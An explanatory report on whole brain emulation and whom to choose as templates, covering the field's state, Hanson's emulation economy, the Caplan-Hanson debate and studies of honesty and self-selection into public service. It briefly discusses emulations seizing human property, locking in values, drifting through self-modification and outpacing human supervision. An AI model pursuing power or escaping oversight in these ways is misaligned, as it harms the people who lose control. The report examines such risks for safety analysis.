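# Choosing whose minds to emulate, and whether people given great power can be trusted

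## What brain emulation is and why the choice of person matters

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing one person's brain in software, closely enough that the software thinks and acts as that person would. The software would be called an emulation, and the person its template. Nobody has emulated a human being, or even a fly. Neuroscientists have written most of the technical literature on the idea, while economists and philosophers have written about how widespread emulation would affect work and government, and some of their work concerns whom to scan. An emulation would start out with its template's memories, skills and morals, and because it is a computer file, its owner could run a million copies at once. If emulations came to hold power or do much of the world's work, the character of the few people scanned early, and of whoever owned the scanners and computers,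 could shape everyone else's lives.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), defines an emulation as a model that matches a system's outputs by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail, whereas a simulation can match them by any means. A language model trained on a person's diary, the report's example of a simulation, might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* draws the same distinction by comparing a weather forecast, which drifts from the real weather after some days, with a laptop program that reproduces the logic of an old games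 console, so that a game keeps behaving as it did on the original machine. The distinction matters for choosing a trustworthy person to emulate because the choice depends on how that person would behave in a position nobody has ever held, and imitations are least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

### From brain to program

To make an emulation, researchers would first record a living person's brain to learn how its neurons fire. They would then map every neuron and every synapse (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another). This map is called a connectome. Finally, they would build a computer model from the map, tune it until it reproduced the recordings, and connect it to a robotic or virtual body so that it could sense and move.

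Mapping the brain would kill a living template. In the standard method, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, technicians fix the brain chemically, remove it, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues call this "an inherently destructive process" and place it after death. Scanners that leave the subject unharmed, such as functional MRI, cannot pick out single neurons. An early template would therefore be somebody who had already died or who had agreed to die for the scan. The choice would be hard to revisit, because nobody could scan or interview the person again if the emulation turned out badly.

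Modelling is the least settled part. Neuroscientists disagree about how much detail an emulation needs. A modeller can treat a neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or write equations for the ion channels in its membrane. Hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond may all matter too. No one can record every neuron in a mammal's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that to remain extremely difficult. They favour learning from worms, fish and flies how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then applying those rules to larger brains.

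Their survey deliberately leaves out whether personality would survive the process, but choosing a template assumes that it would. If an emulation had its template's memories and manner of speaking but a slightly different conscience, even the most careful vetting of the template would be of little use.

### Copying, speed-up and saved states

Three properties of software would set an emulation apart from the person it came from, and most of what economists and philosophers have written about emulations follows from them.

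A copy is one running instance of a template. Two copies start out identical and diverge as each has its own experiences. All the copies descended from one template form a copy family, which the economist Robin Hanson calls a clan. Training a surgeon takes decades, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. With emulation, copies of one trained surgeon could staff every hospital able to pay for the computers.

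Speed-up is the number of years an emulation experiences for each calendar year. At a speed-up of 100, a forty-year career fits into less than five months. The maximum speed-up could depend on how much computing power an owner can buy. Speed-up affects supervision as well as output. If a human inspector visited once a day, an emulation at that same speed-up of 100 would live through more than three months between visits.

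A saved state is a stored snapshot of an emulation from which its owner can start new copies. People who play old console games on a laptop do something similar when they save a game and return to that moment after a mistake. The owner of a saved state could start the same person from the same moment a thousand times, and none of the copies would remember the others. The snapshot stays the same even as the running copies change, and anyone who stole the file could use it just as its owner could.

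### The emulation-first path

People in AI safety ask whom to emulate because of a strategy called the emulation-first path, which aims to create human emulations before artificial minds of superhuman ability exist, so that the emulations can help make those minds safe. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the record of a meeting of some thirty researchers near Oxford, argues that software built directly on a human brain would be "human-aligned" for that reason alone, and that it might lessen the danger from AI whose aims are not. The organisers attached three conditions: very capable AI must not arrive too soon, a concerted effort must be able to bring emulation forward by a good deal, and the hurry must not create new risks or ethical problems. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, a briefing by a careers-advice charity, also lists inherited human motives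 as an advantage, but adds that humans "can be untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel" and that their motives might not survive in so strange an environment. Safety under this strategy therefore depends on the person whose motives the emulation inherits.

### The technology in late 2026

Researchers have complete connectomes only for very small animals. They have mapped the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, several times. A connectome of the fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, followed in October 2024. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*). The largest dense reconstruction that Zanichelli and colleagues list for mice is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest they list for humans is also about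 a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it.

The cost of mapping neurons and their connections has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than a fish larva's. The images alone would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

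Large simulations are easier to get than good data. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reported that researchers had run a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. But a model can have the right number of neurons without reproducing the brain of any particular person or mouse.

The closest thing to a public demonstration of brain emulation came in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The engineers connected an existing model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 highly simplified neurons,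 to an existing model of its body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, into activity in the matching sensory neurons and calculates how that activity spreads through the connectome. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from brain to body, and the program reads the activity of a few of them. That activity sets the speed and direction of walking, or triggers grooming or feeding, and controllers trained in advance on the movements of real flies then move the body.

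So the brain model never computes how to move six legs. In a living fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do that, and the demonstration includes none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues made the point by experiment in a preprint, *The digital sphinx*. They attached a model of a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained a network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Philip Shiu of Eon conceded to The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

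For this report, the virtual fly's most important limitation is that it cannot learn. Eon Systems lists plasticity, learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger as "largely missing". An emulated person with the same gaps would form no memories after the scan and could not hold a job for a day. It could not be corrupted by power either, because it could not change. The episode also showed that the field has no agreed test for success. Carboncopies, a foundation for emulation research, responded to the publicity by calling for careful definitions and validation metrics. Zanichelli and colleagues had already named the lack of standard evaluation criteria as one of the field's main problems.

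Stanford University took another route in November 2026. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out a plan to train a large AI model, for research and medicine, on recordings from people who watch, listen, remember and describe what they saw inside two kinds of harmless scanner. One scanner is precise to about a millimetre and the other to about a millisecond. The team hopes for some 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), which also reported doubts about the project's usefulness and feasibility. Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reported that, as of 11 November, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit anyone. The institute hopes the model will infer brain activity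 in finer detail than the scanners record, but a model that pools data from about 100 people would describe human brains in general. By the definitions above, it would be a simulation without a template.

Artificial intelligence is far ahead of brain emulation. Companies already sell AI systems that do skilled work, while nobody has produced a validated emulation of any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. For now, evidence about how a template would behave has to come from ordinary people with ordinary amounts of power.

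### One template, a million copies

Choosing whose brain to emulate looks like hiring, in that candidates take some kind of test and somebody picks from those who pass. The arithmetic of the test is also the same. Suppose 10,000 people come forward, and 1% of them would abuse power if they had it. Suppose also that the test catches 80% of those people and wrongly rejects 20% of the others.

| | Would abuse power | Would not | Total |
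|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Rejected | 80 | 1,980 | 2,060 |
| Passed | 20 | 7,920 | 7,940 |

Of the 7,940 people who pass, 20 would abuse power, or about 0.25%. The test cuts the risk to a quarter of what it was, but it also turns away 1,980 people who would have done no harm.

Suppose an employer has a million posts to fill. If it hires a million different people from a much larger pool, screened in the same way, about 2,500 of them will be bad, and the actual number will typically differ from that by only 50 or so. If instead it picks one person who passed and runs a million copies, the average number of bad workers is still about 2,500, but the only possible outcomes are that none of the copies is bad, which has a 99.75% chance, or that all of them are, which has a 0.25% chance.

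Some employers would gladly take the second bargain and fill every post with copies of one person. No workforce of a million people has ever been free of abusers, and an employer with only one person to vet can spend the whole budget on that person. But if the gamble fails, it is harder to recover. An ordinary institution survives its 2,500 bad employees because the other 997,500 can notice them, refuse their orders and give evidence against them. When every post is held by a copy of the same person, the auditor shares the dishonest cashier's failings, and so does the judge who would hear the case. Dismissing the culprits would mean dismissing everyone. Time would not help much either, because digital people do not age or die and, 80,000 Hours warns, could lock in their values for a very long time.

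The 0.25% figure depends on the two accuracy rates, which are invented and probably higher than real integrity tests achieve. It depends just as much on the assumption that 1% of candidates would abuse such power, and nobody knows the true share for power on this scale. If it were 20%, the same test would pass 400 candidates who would abuse the power and 6,400 who would not, and the chance that the chosen template is bad would be nearly 6%.

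The calculation also treats abuse of power as a fixed trait that a person either has or lacks. Copies diverge, so a million of them in different jobs might not all abuse power. The "all or none" assumption fits best when the copies have only just started from the same saved state. But a weakness that appears only under a pressure the test didn't apply could show up in every copy that faces that pressure.

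## Hanson's emulation economy: when the market chooses whom to copy

In the hiring example above, an employer tested 10,000 candidates and picked one. Since 1994, Robin Hanson has been working out what would happen if nobody planned the workforce as a whole. In his scenario, lenders and employers pay for whichever copies they expect to earn the most, and emulations agree or refuse to be copied.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed that engineers would learn to model small pieces of brain before they could write software as capable as a person. Skilled people could then be copied as easily as software, and he asked how that would affect their pay.

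### The contract lawyer

His example is an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She has no particular wish for more people like herself, and she would keep her own job, spouse and paintings, so the copy would have to start from nothing. Hanson supposes that she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. Since the copy can also work as a contract lawyer, that depends largely on whether its wages, plus the interest on any savings it started with, would pay for the barest life she would still think better than none.

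While lawyers are well paid, she would readily agree to be copied. The copy could even borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its wages. Hanson then allows for her feelings about copies, since she might enjoy their company but dislike competing with them. Those feelings raise or lower the minimum income at which she would agree, but there is still a minimum, and she would keep agreeing as long as the income was above it.

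Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes down their pay. Suppose (the figures are invented) that contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year, and that three equally good emulated lawyers agree to be copied as long as each copy will earn a minimum amount, including enough to cover computer costs. Ann's minimum is $90,000, Beth's is $50,000 and Carla's is $20,000. At first, all three are copied. Ann stops when pay falls to $90,000, and Beth stops at $50,000. Carla's copies keep multiplying until pay is about $20,000. By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, most of them copies of Carla, and the copies of Ann and Beth have either left the profession or are working for less than they think makes life worthwhile.

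Hanson adds in a footnote that the relevant wage is the pay for a given amount of work. If a lawyer wants at least *m* dollars a year and can draft *q* contracts a year, she will accept as little as *m*/*q* dollars a contract, and the price settles near the lowest *m*/*q* among willing lawyers. Someone twice as productive as Carla could insist on twice her income and still match her price.

Wages would collapse even if most emulations refused to be copied on such terms, provided that a few accepted and did not conspire to keep pay up. The collapse would also require lenders, spare computers and laws that permit copying. Hanson expected emulations without good bodies to compete badly for physical work, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. He adds that copies would need time to learn each job alongside colleagues, and that a million versions of one mind might have too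 few ideas between them for creative trades. These limits would slow the takeover or keep it out of some professions, but they would not help Ann and Beth compete with Carla.

The same process would select among values. Hanson expected the values of "the few initial uploads with the most extreme values" to dominate soon, by which he mainly meant people who would value life even when it was hard and badly paid. Investors would speed this up by looking for capable people whose values were extreme and "pliable", since they would be the most likely to repay a loan. Selection would also favour people who did not mind a copy's death. A venture might occasionally pay off hugely but usually leave the copy bankrupt and evicted from its computer. Someone who considers that little worse than forgetting a drunken party would keep taking the bet, and her copy family would grow.

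### From a few dozen templates to a thousand

In 1994 Hanson thought that copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every kind of job. This could happen if scanning a brain cost far more than copying a file, or if computers were already cheap enough to run the first emulations very fast, because the early emulations would then have long experience and good reputations before any latecomer arrived. He also argued that political delay would make this concentration worse, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime and the first emulations would start with a bigger lead. Delay would therefore allow more time to vet the people to be copied, but it would also make the choice matter more.

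Hanson (2016) gives a higher number in the introduction to *The Age of Em*, where most emulations, which he calls "ems", descend from "the thousand humans best suited for em jobs". In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he put the number lower, at "the best few hundred humans". He imagines billions and perhaps trillions of emulations, so each human copied could have a billion copies on average.

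He expects so few because a small advantage would be enough to win. Today the best surgeon in the world can treat only so many patients, so the second best still has plenty of work. In a draft passage for the revised edition, posted on his blog as *Boost For Being Best* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson estimates the gap between two such people. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of ten billion people is about 6.4 standard deviations above the average, and the runner-up is about 0.15 of a standard deviation behind. Using today's spread of wages to convert this into output, he finds that the best person at a task is four or five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over 3% more productive than the runner-up. Few human employers would notice a 3% difference, but an employer who can fill every post with copies of either person, at the same computing cost, has no reason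 to use the runner-up.

Different jobs suit different people, which keeps the number of templates well above one. Hanson also expects the leading families to entrench themselves. Everyone would know each family by a single name, such as John, and the families would know one another very well and discriminate against rarer ones. The figure of a thousand is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Hanson says he picked some of the book's figures for simplicity, and he discusses a variation with many more successful families. He is more definite about pay. He expects almost all wages to be within about four times the cost of renting the hardware by the time a thousand scanned people compete for work and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are available.

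Hanson thinks the winners would be about as exceptional as Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. Based on research into which traits go with productivity at work, he predicts that they would tend to be clever, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted, emotionally stable, religious and married, and to rise early. They might work twelve hours a day. They would also act like the people who get and keep power in organisations today, who promote themselves and flatter their bosses more than others do, and criticise their bosses less.

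They would also have to be relaxed about short-lived copies. Hanson expects most of the copies running at any moment to be "spurs", which work on a task for a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. An emulation would normally have to approve each new copy, and could ask beforehand about the job and the colleagues. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, pointed out in his *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex that anyone who disliked the idea of short-lived copies would be left behind.

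The introduction's long list of traits also includes "honest" and "law-abiding", but much of Hanson's reasoning here concerns the circumstances in which emulations would live. Copy families would be legally liable for their members and would police them to protect the family's reputation. Most workers would be old in experience, and older people lie less and commit fewer crimes. An emulation facing an unusual temptation would also have to suspect that it was in a simulation built to test its loyalty. These circumstances could keep a contract lawyer honest, but they would do much less to restrain a family that controlled the courts or ran the simulations.

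The book also assumes that when emulations arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability. That now looks unlikely, because AI is far ahead of emulation. AI may take most of the jobs that Hanson's emulations compete for before any emulation exists. But people might still insist on human minds for some jobs, such as judging cases or supervising AI, and if those hiring cared mostly about cost and output, Carla would get these jobs too.

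### Caplan's docile workers

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague in economics at George Mason University, reviewed the book on Econlib in June 2016 and thought Hanson was wrong about which people would be copied. If a tiny, hand-picked group supplies all the copies, he asked, why wouldn't it consist of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve their employers without complaint? He thought emulations selected so heavily for docility would "pose no serious threat to mankind". This relieved him, because he thought that without such selection, emulations would probably seize everything humans owned.

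In his reply, *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson concedes that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than today's workers and might work longer hours. He points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. But he denies that fear gets the best out of people. Threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour, and employers who want creativity, careful thought or persuasion mostly rely on other motives. Hanson prefers to predict what emulations will be like by looking at the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not tortured to make them work.

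In *The Age of Em* (Bet On It), a post named after the book, Caplan answered that research on motivation deals with workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists were not free to quit, and they quickly built him a bomb under threat of death. Caplan argued that slave-owners in the past held back from harsher threats because they did not know what each slave could do. An owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine workers in ten. Copying would remove that uncertainty. In a post that July, Caplan described how an owner could start a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, record what they achieved and hold every later copy to the same standard on pain of torture. He expected neither the public nor the courts to object, since most people would not see software as human. He concluded that a large majority of emulations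 would be "effectively slaves".

Peter McCluskey, commenting below that post, doubted that owners would know so much. Hanson thinks emulations would typically run a thousand times faster than humans, so an owner who checked on a worker every day would do so only about once every three years of the worker's life. McCluskey compared this to the longest sea voyages of past centuries, a setting where slavery did not flourish.

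Hanson also questioned whether the meekest workers are the best. Scott Alexander had predicted that owners would drug emulations until they thought about nothing but their task. In *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replied that people get more done when they take breaks, that a wandering mind finds hidden problems, and that workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who are good at office politics. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), he challenged Caplan to name any highly productive worker who was robot-like in Caplan's sense.

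Caplan and Hanson did not settle the matter. Caplan checked five random pages of the book and judged it 80% wrong, while Hanson reviewed Caplan's verdicts and put the figure at 63%. Hanson then read up on the economics of slavery and found no support for Caplan. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that this review of the literature was too quick and that some of its statements were "simply wrong". But Caplan was surely right that the "entire analysis hinges on which people get emulated," and economists have no standard theory of that.

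Caplan's prediction seems most plausible for routine work, where an owner can measure output and has little use for initiative, and Hanson's for management and research. But docile emulations would not necessarily be safe, and Caplan's own best example counts against him, because the obedient Soviet physicists built a nuclear arsenal for Stalin. Obedient workers are safe for whoever gives the orders, but they endanger everyone else if the orders are bad. The employers Caplan describes would have screened out anyone likely to refuse a bad order or give evidence about it.

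### Who would volunteer

In *Caplan Debate Status* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson gave Caplan another answer. The first scans would kill the people scanned, so either those people expect decent treatment as emulations or somebody is killing them against their will. That gives emulations some protection, but only if the volunteers have judged their future owners correctly. Volunteers who die in the scan cannot enforce the owners' promises, and someone who steals a copy of the file will not have promised them anything.

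Requiring consent also limits who can be scanned, because few people would agree to it. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers. A healthy surgeon of forty-five would give up perhaps forty years of life for a procedure that might produce a damaged emulation or none at all. In 1994 Hanson warned that early emulations with errors in details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion would probably go mad or attempt suicide. The people with the skills employers most wanted would have the most to lose, and those who volunteered anyway would be unusually tolerant of risk.

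A small calculation illustrates how strong this effect could be. Suppose that one in a thousand of a country's ten million adults is reckless, and that a tenth of the reckless would volunteer, compared with one in ten thousand of everyone else. There would be 1,000 reckless volunteers and 999 others, so about half the candidates would be reckless before any testing, compared with 0.1% of the population. The rates are invented, but they show why a screening programme could not take its base rate from the general public.

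Reckless people are not necessarily dishonest, and some volunteers would have sound reasons, such as a terminal illness. But such a pool would be short of caution, which matters a great deal on the emulation-first path, where emulations would judge the safety of new AI.

Selection would continue after the scan. An emulation could try to make itself more intelligent by trial and error. It would start a batch of copies, alter each one at random, keep whichever did best on some test, and repeat. Nobody would need to understand the brain to do this. But most random changes to a brain do harm, so every round would create many damaged versions of the person running the experiment. People horrified by that would refuse, and would fall behind those who weren't. Values could also drift, because a copy might do very well on an intelligence test after it had stopped caring about anything its template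 cared about. Hanson foresaw a cruder version in 1994, in which investors try out the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, on copies restarted from the same moment. He did not advocate this, but he expected that someone would do it if it worked.

Governments could weaken both filters by regulating emulation heavily or giving one organisation a monopoly, so that cautious developers no longer lost to reckless ones. Under a monopoly, the outcome would depend on the monopolist's character. Developers could also leave long gaps between rounds of self-modification so that the improved copies had time to check for changes in their own values, or they could stop after a modest gain and have the cleverer minds work on AI safety. Either plan fails if one group with the technology refuses to take part. The early volunteers might be more careful than the argument suggests, since many people now interested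 in emulation, including the organisers of the workshop near Oxford, became interested because they worried about AI. But other kinds of people would apply once being copied became profitable.

Another remedy is to scan people who are already cryopreserved, meaning that their bodies or brains were cooled and stored after legal death, so that no living person would have to die. Hanson suggested in a footnote that many of the first emulations might be cryonics patients, if it were easier to get legal permission to dissect their brains and experiment on them, and he advised such patients to leave explicit consent. They would still be an unusual group, since they arranged to be preserved in the hope of later revival. An assessor could not interview them and would have to rely on documents and the memories of anyone still alive who had known them.

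People who worry about AI could try to improve this pool by persuading careful, public-spirited people to sign up for preservation and ask for early revival. But whoever goes first runs the greatest risk that an immature technique will destroy the brain without producing a working emulation, so even this plan would favour people who are comfortable with a low chance of success.

Neither productivity nor willingness selects for good character. Suppose Ann refuses to draft contracts that cheat somebody. She drafts fewer contracts a year, so she has to charge more for each, and Carla, who accepts every client, undercuts her. Employers would pay for honesty towards themselves, at least where they could check it, but they would have little reason to pay for honesty towards strangers, or for restraint in a worker who might one day be too powerful to dismiss. Both saints and fanatics might be willing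 to die for a scan.

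## Who applies for public office: honesty tests in India and Denmark

No one has yet recruited people to have their brains scanned for emulation, but governments recruit civil servants every year, and some of those jobs offer chances to take bribes or draw pay for work not done. If those chances attract dishonest applicants, the result is adverse selection, which means that an offer tends to draw the people least suited to it. Economists have tested for this by measuring students' honesty before their careers begin and asking what jobs they want. Students who preferred government jobs tended to be less honest than their peers in India, but more honest in Denmark.

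### The dice task

Asking people whether they are dishonest is a poor way to find out, so the dice task gives them a chance to cheat. The economists Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi tried it on Swiss students. Each person rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns more for a higher one. Nobody can prove that any one person lied, but honest reports would average about 3.5, so if a large group averages 4.5, some of its members almost certainly lied.

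Researchers can estimate how much each person cheats, rather than only how much the group does, if everyone rolls many times. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) had every participant roll 42 times and added up the reported numbers. An honest person's total would average 147, and only about one honest person in a hundred would reach 173. Someone who reports 200 has almost certainly cheated, but a total of 160 could come from a lucky honest person or a cautious cheat.

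Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, used an online version. Students thought of a number from one to six, watched a die roll on the screen and then reported which number they had been thinking of. Each correct guess earned them two Danish kroner, about 33 US cents, and they played 40 rounds. An honest student would be right about 6.7 times. If *Y* is the number of correct guesses a student reports, the estimated cheat rate is

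6/5 × (*Y*/40 − 1/6)

The formula assumes that a student who cheats in a round always reports a win. Someone who cheats in a fraction *θ* of rounds will therefore report a win in 1/6 + 5/6 × *θ* of them on average, and solving for *θ* gives the estimated cheat rate. A student who reports 20 correct guesses gets a rate of 40%, and one who reports 40 gets 100%. An unlucky honest student who reports only four gets −8%. Nobody can cheat at a negative rate, but allowing such values keeps the estimates right on average.

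### Bangalore and Copenhagen

In 2012, Hanna and Wang asked 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore to roll dice and report their scores. Cheating was common, with 34% of the students reporting totals that only 1% of honest people would reach. Government jobs appealed to more of the students with above-median totals than of the rest, by a margin of 6.3 percentage points, though this difference is statistically weak. The evidence is firmer across the full range of scores, where each standard deviation increase went with a 4.2-percentage-point rise in the chance of preferring government work. The students also divided 50 rupees between themselves and a charity. Those who kept more were more likely to want government work, even among students with similar dice scores.

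To check whether cheating in a game played for a few rupees is related to corruption, Hanna and Wang gave the dice task to 165 nurses at government health centres in the same state. Inspectors had recorded attendance at these centres on surprise visits over the previous two years. Staying at home and collecting the day's pay is a small fraud. Nurses with above-median dice scores were absent a little over 7 percentage points more often than the others. Their scores had no relation to the attendance of the doctor at the same centre, so a remote site or slack management probably doesn't explain the link. Few tests of honesty have been compared with real misconduct this directly. Still, Hanna and Wang had to reward the nurses with sweets because they could not give government staff cash, and skipping work is very different from selling a verdict.

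In Denmark, Barfort and colleagues invited 3,000 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen to take an honesty test in December 2014, and used the results of 862. About 60% of the Danish state's administrative employees have a degree in one of these subjects or a related one. The average cheat rate was 42%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two of eight kinds of job cheated 36% of the time, and the rest 46%. On four other measures, students with more interest in public service also cheated less. By the end of 2017, 155 of the students had graduated and found work, and their earlier answers predicted fairly well which jobs they took. The difference in cheating between the public and private sectors was about as large in this group, but with so few people it could have been chance.

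A ten-point gap also leaves many cheats among the would-be officials. About a fifth of the Danish students cheated at practically every opportunity, and roughly 35% of these heavy cheats still preferred public administration. On those figures, about 17% of the students who wanted to be administrators would cheat nearly every time, compared with about 22% of the others. Even in Denmark, which regularly ranks as the least corrupt country in the world, an employer who relied on honest people choosing to apply would still hire many cheats.

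### Why the sign changes

Hanna and Wang use a simple model of who applies. A graduate prefers government if

*k* + *g*(*P*, *C*) > *f*(*A*)

Here *k* is the government salary, and *f*(*A*) is what a private employer would pay, which rises with the graduate's ability, *A*. *g*(*P*, *C*) is the government job's value to the graduate beyond salary. It is larger for people who enjoy serving the public (*P*) and for people willing to cheat (*C*).

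Suppose the government pays $30,000 and a firm offers an able graduate $50,000. She will choose government only if public service, bribes, or both together are worth more than $20,000 to her. A weaker graduate with a private offer of $29,000 would choose government for the salary alone. An entrance exam that admits the ablest applicants could therefore admit unusually many idealists or unusually many crooks, depending on which of them the job rewards more. Hanna and Wang add that able people find the exam easier to prepare for, which could cancel the effect. That may be what happens in India, where dishonesty predicted an interest in government about equally well among stronger and weaker students, so choosing the ablest applicants would not have made the civil service more or less honest.

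The Danish civil service offers much less to someone who wants money. Bribery is rare, and private employers pay new graduates in these subjects about 5,000 kroner ($833) a month more. Students who ranked pay among their top two of five job features were 20 points less likely to prefer public administration, and they cheated 8 points more. Students who gave more to charity cheated less and were keener on public service. Barfort and colleagues found that students' ranking of pay and their giving to charity together accounted for about 30% of the gap in cheating between would-be administrators and other students.

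The students also chose between a public and a private job at nine hypothetical differences in pay. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner a month more, those who still chose the public job had an average cheat rate of 31%, compared with 43% for those who chose the private one. The gap narrowed as public pay rose. Once the public job paid 10,000 kroner more, the students who chose it cheated more on average than those who chose the private job.

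The students were answering hypothetical questions, and at the extremes few chose the worse-paid job, so the estimates there are rough. Barfort and colleagues do not advise corrupt countries to cut salaries, because a well-paid official has more to lose if caught. Hanna and Wang also cite two field experiments in which recruiters varied what they told potential applicants for government jobs. Some messages attracted abler applicants who were no less public-spirited, but neither experiment measured honesty.

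A country's level of corruption alone doesn't predict whether public jobs will attract honest or dishonest people, either. An earlier study of 60 Indonesian students, which Hanna and Wang describe, found no link between behaviour in a bribery game and the jobs the students wanted. PONARS Eurasia's *Self-Selection into the Public Sector When Corruption Is Widespread* groups Ukraine with India, and says one would expect Russia to resemble them. But when Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption is Widespread*, tested students at two Russian universities, those who wanted public-sector careers were less willing to cheat or bribe and gave more to others. One explanation is that Russian officials mostly become corrupt after they are hired. Results from two universities are weak evidence for that. If it is right, though, a template could honestly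 pass every test before the scan and the copies could still become corrupt in the job.

People also sort themselves after they are hired. *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* cites evidence that honest people tend to leave groups with unethical leaders while dishonest people stay, and that financial advisers with a record of misconduct are more likely to join firms that deceive their clients. So an institution that starts with a few bad leaders can get worse even if nobody's character changes.

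Politics can attract able people too. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compared Swedish politicians with the population they represent, using tests that the armed forces gave young men at conscription. The politicians scored higher on both intelligence and leadership, even compared with men from the same families, and they came from richer and poorer homes in fairly even proportions. This is good evidence against the idea that public office always attracts the mediocre. It is weaker evidence about who comes forward, because parties and voters had already chosen among the candidates. The scores also don't show whether the politicians were honest, since a man can score well on leadership and still take bribes.

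### An advertisement for prison life

In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues at Stanford University put male students in a mock prison, some as guards and some as prisoners. They stopped the experiment after six days because guards were abusing prisoners. All the participants had answered a newspaper advertisement for "a psychological study of prison life", so they may not have been typical. Textbooks still often cite the experiment as proof that a bad situation can make ordinary people cruel.

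Carnahan and McFarland (2007), in *Revisiting the Stanford Prison Experiment*, tested this by placing nearly the same advertisement, offering $70 a day, in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee. Other student newspapers carried a version without the words "of prison life". They then excluded applicants who reported mental health problems, criminal records or more than one fight or theft since age 13, and anyone whose close family had a history of mental illness or crime. That left 30 volunteers for the prison study and 61 for the other.

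The prison volunteers scored higher on aggression, authoritarianism, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and social dominance (a preference for some groups ranking above others). They scored lower on empathy and altruism. The differences were moderate, from a quarter of a point for empathy to about two-thirds of a point for aggression on five-point scales, and most of the prison volunteers' averages were near the middle of the scale. Using the seven scores, Carnahan and McFarland correctly identified which advertisement 80% of the applicants had answered. Guessing the ordinary study for everyone would have been right for 67%, and they identified only 16 of the 30 prison volunteers.

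The two groups were also recruited differently. The ordinary advertisement drew enough people in two weeks, but the prison one did not, so Carnahan and McFarland ran it again at two universities where the ordinary version had already appeared. Twelve of the 30 prison-study applicants came from those universities, and some of them may have seen the first advertisement and ignored it. Applicants may also have given the answers they thought would suit a prison study. To test that, the researchers asked other students to fill in the questionnaire as if they were applying. Mentioning prison made no difference to those students' scores, which makes faking less likely, but unlike the real applicants, they were not competing for $70 a day.

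Researchers have disagreed for years about what this means for the Stanford prison experiment. Craig Haney, who helped to run it, maintained in a 2018 statement that he and his colleagues chose participants for their psychological health and normality, so that personality could not explain the result. Carnahan and McFarland point out that the Stanford participants averaged about 4.57 on an old scale of authoritarianism, compared with 3.78 when psychologists developed the scale and 4.73 in a sample of San Quentin prisoners. McFarland and Carnahan later replied to Haney and Zimbardo in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* (2009), arguing that the experiment had not taken enough account of who volunteers and who gets picked.

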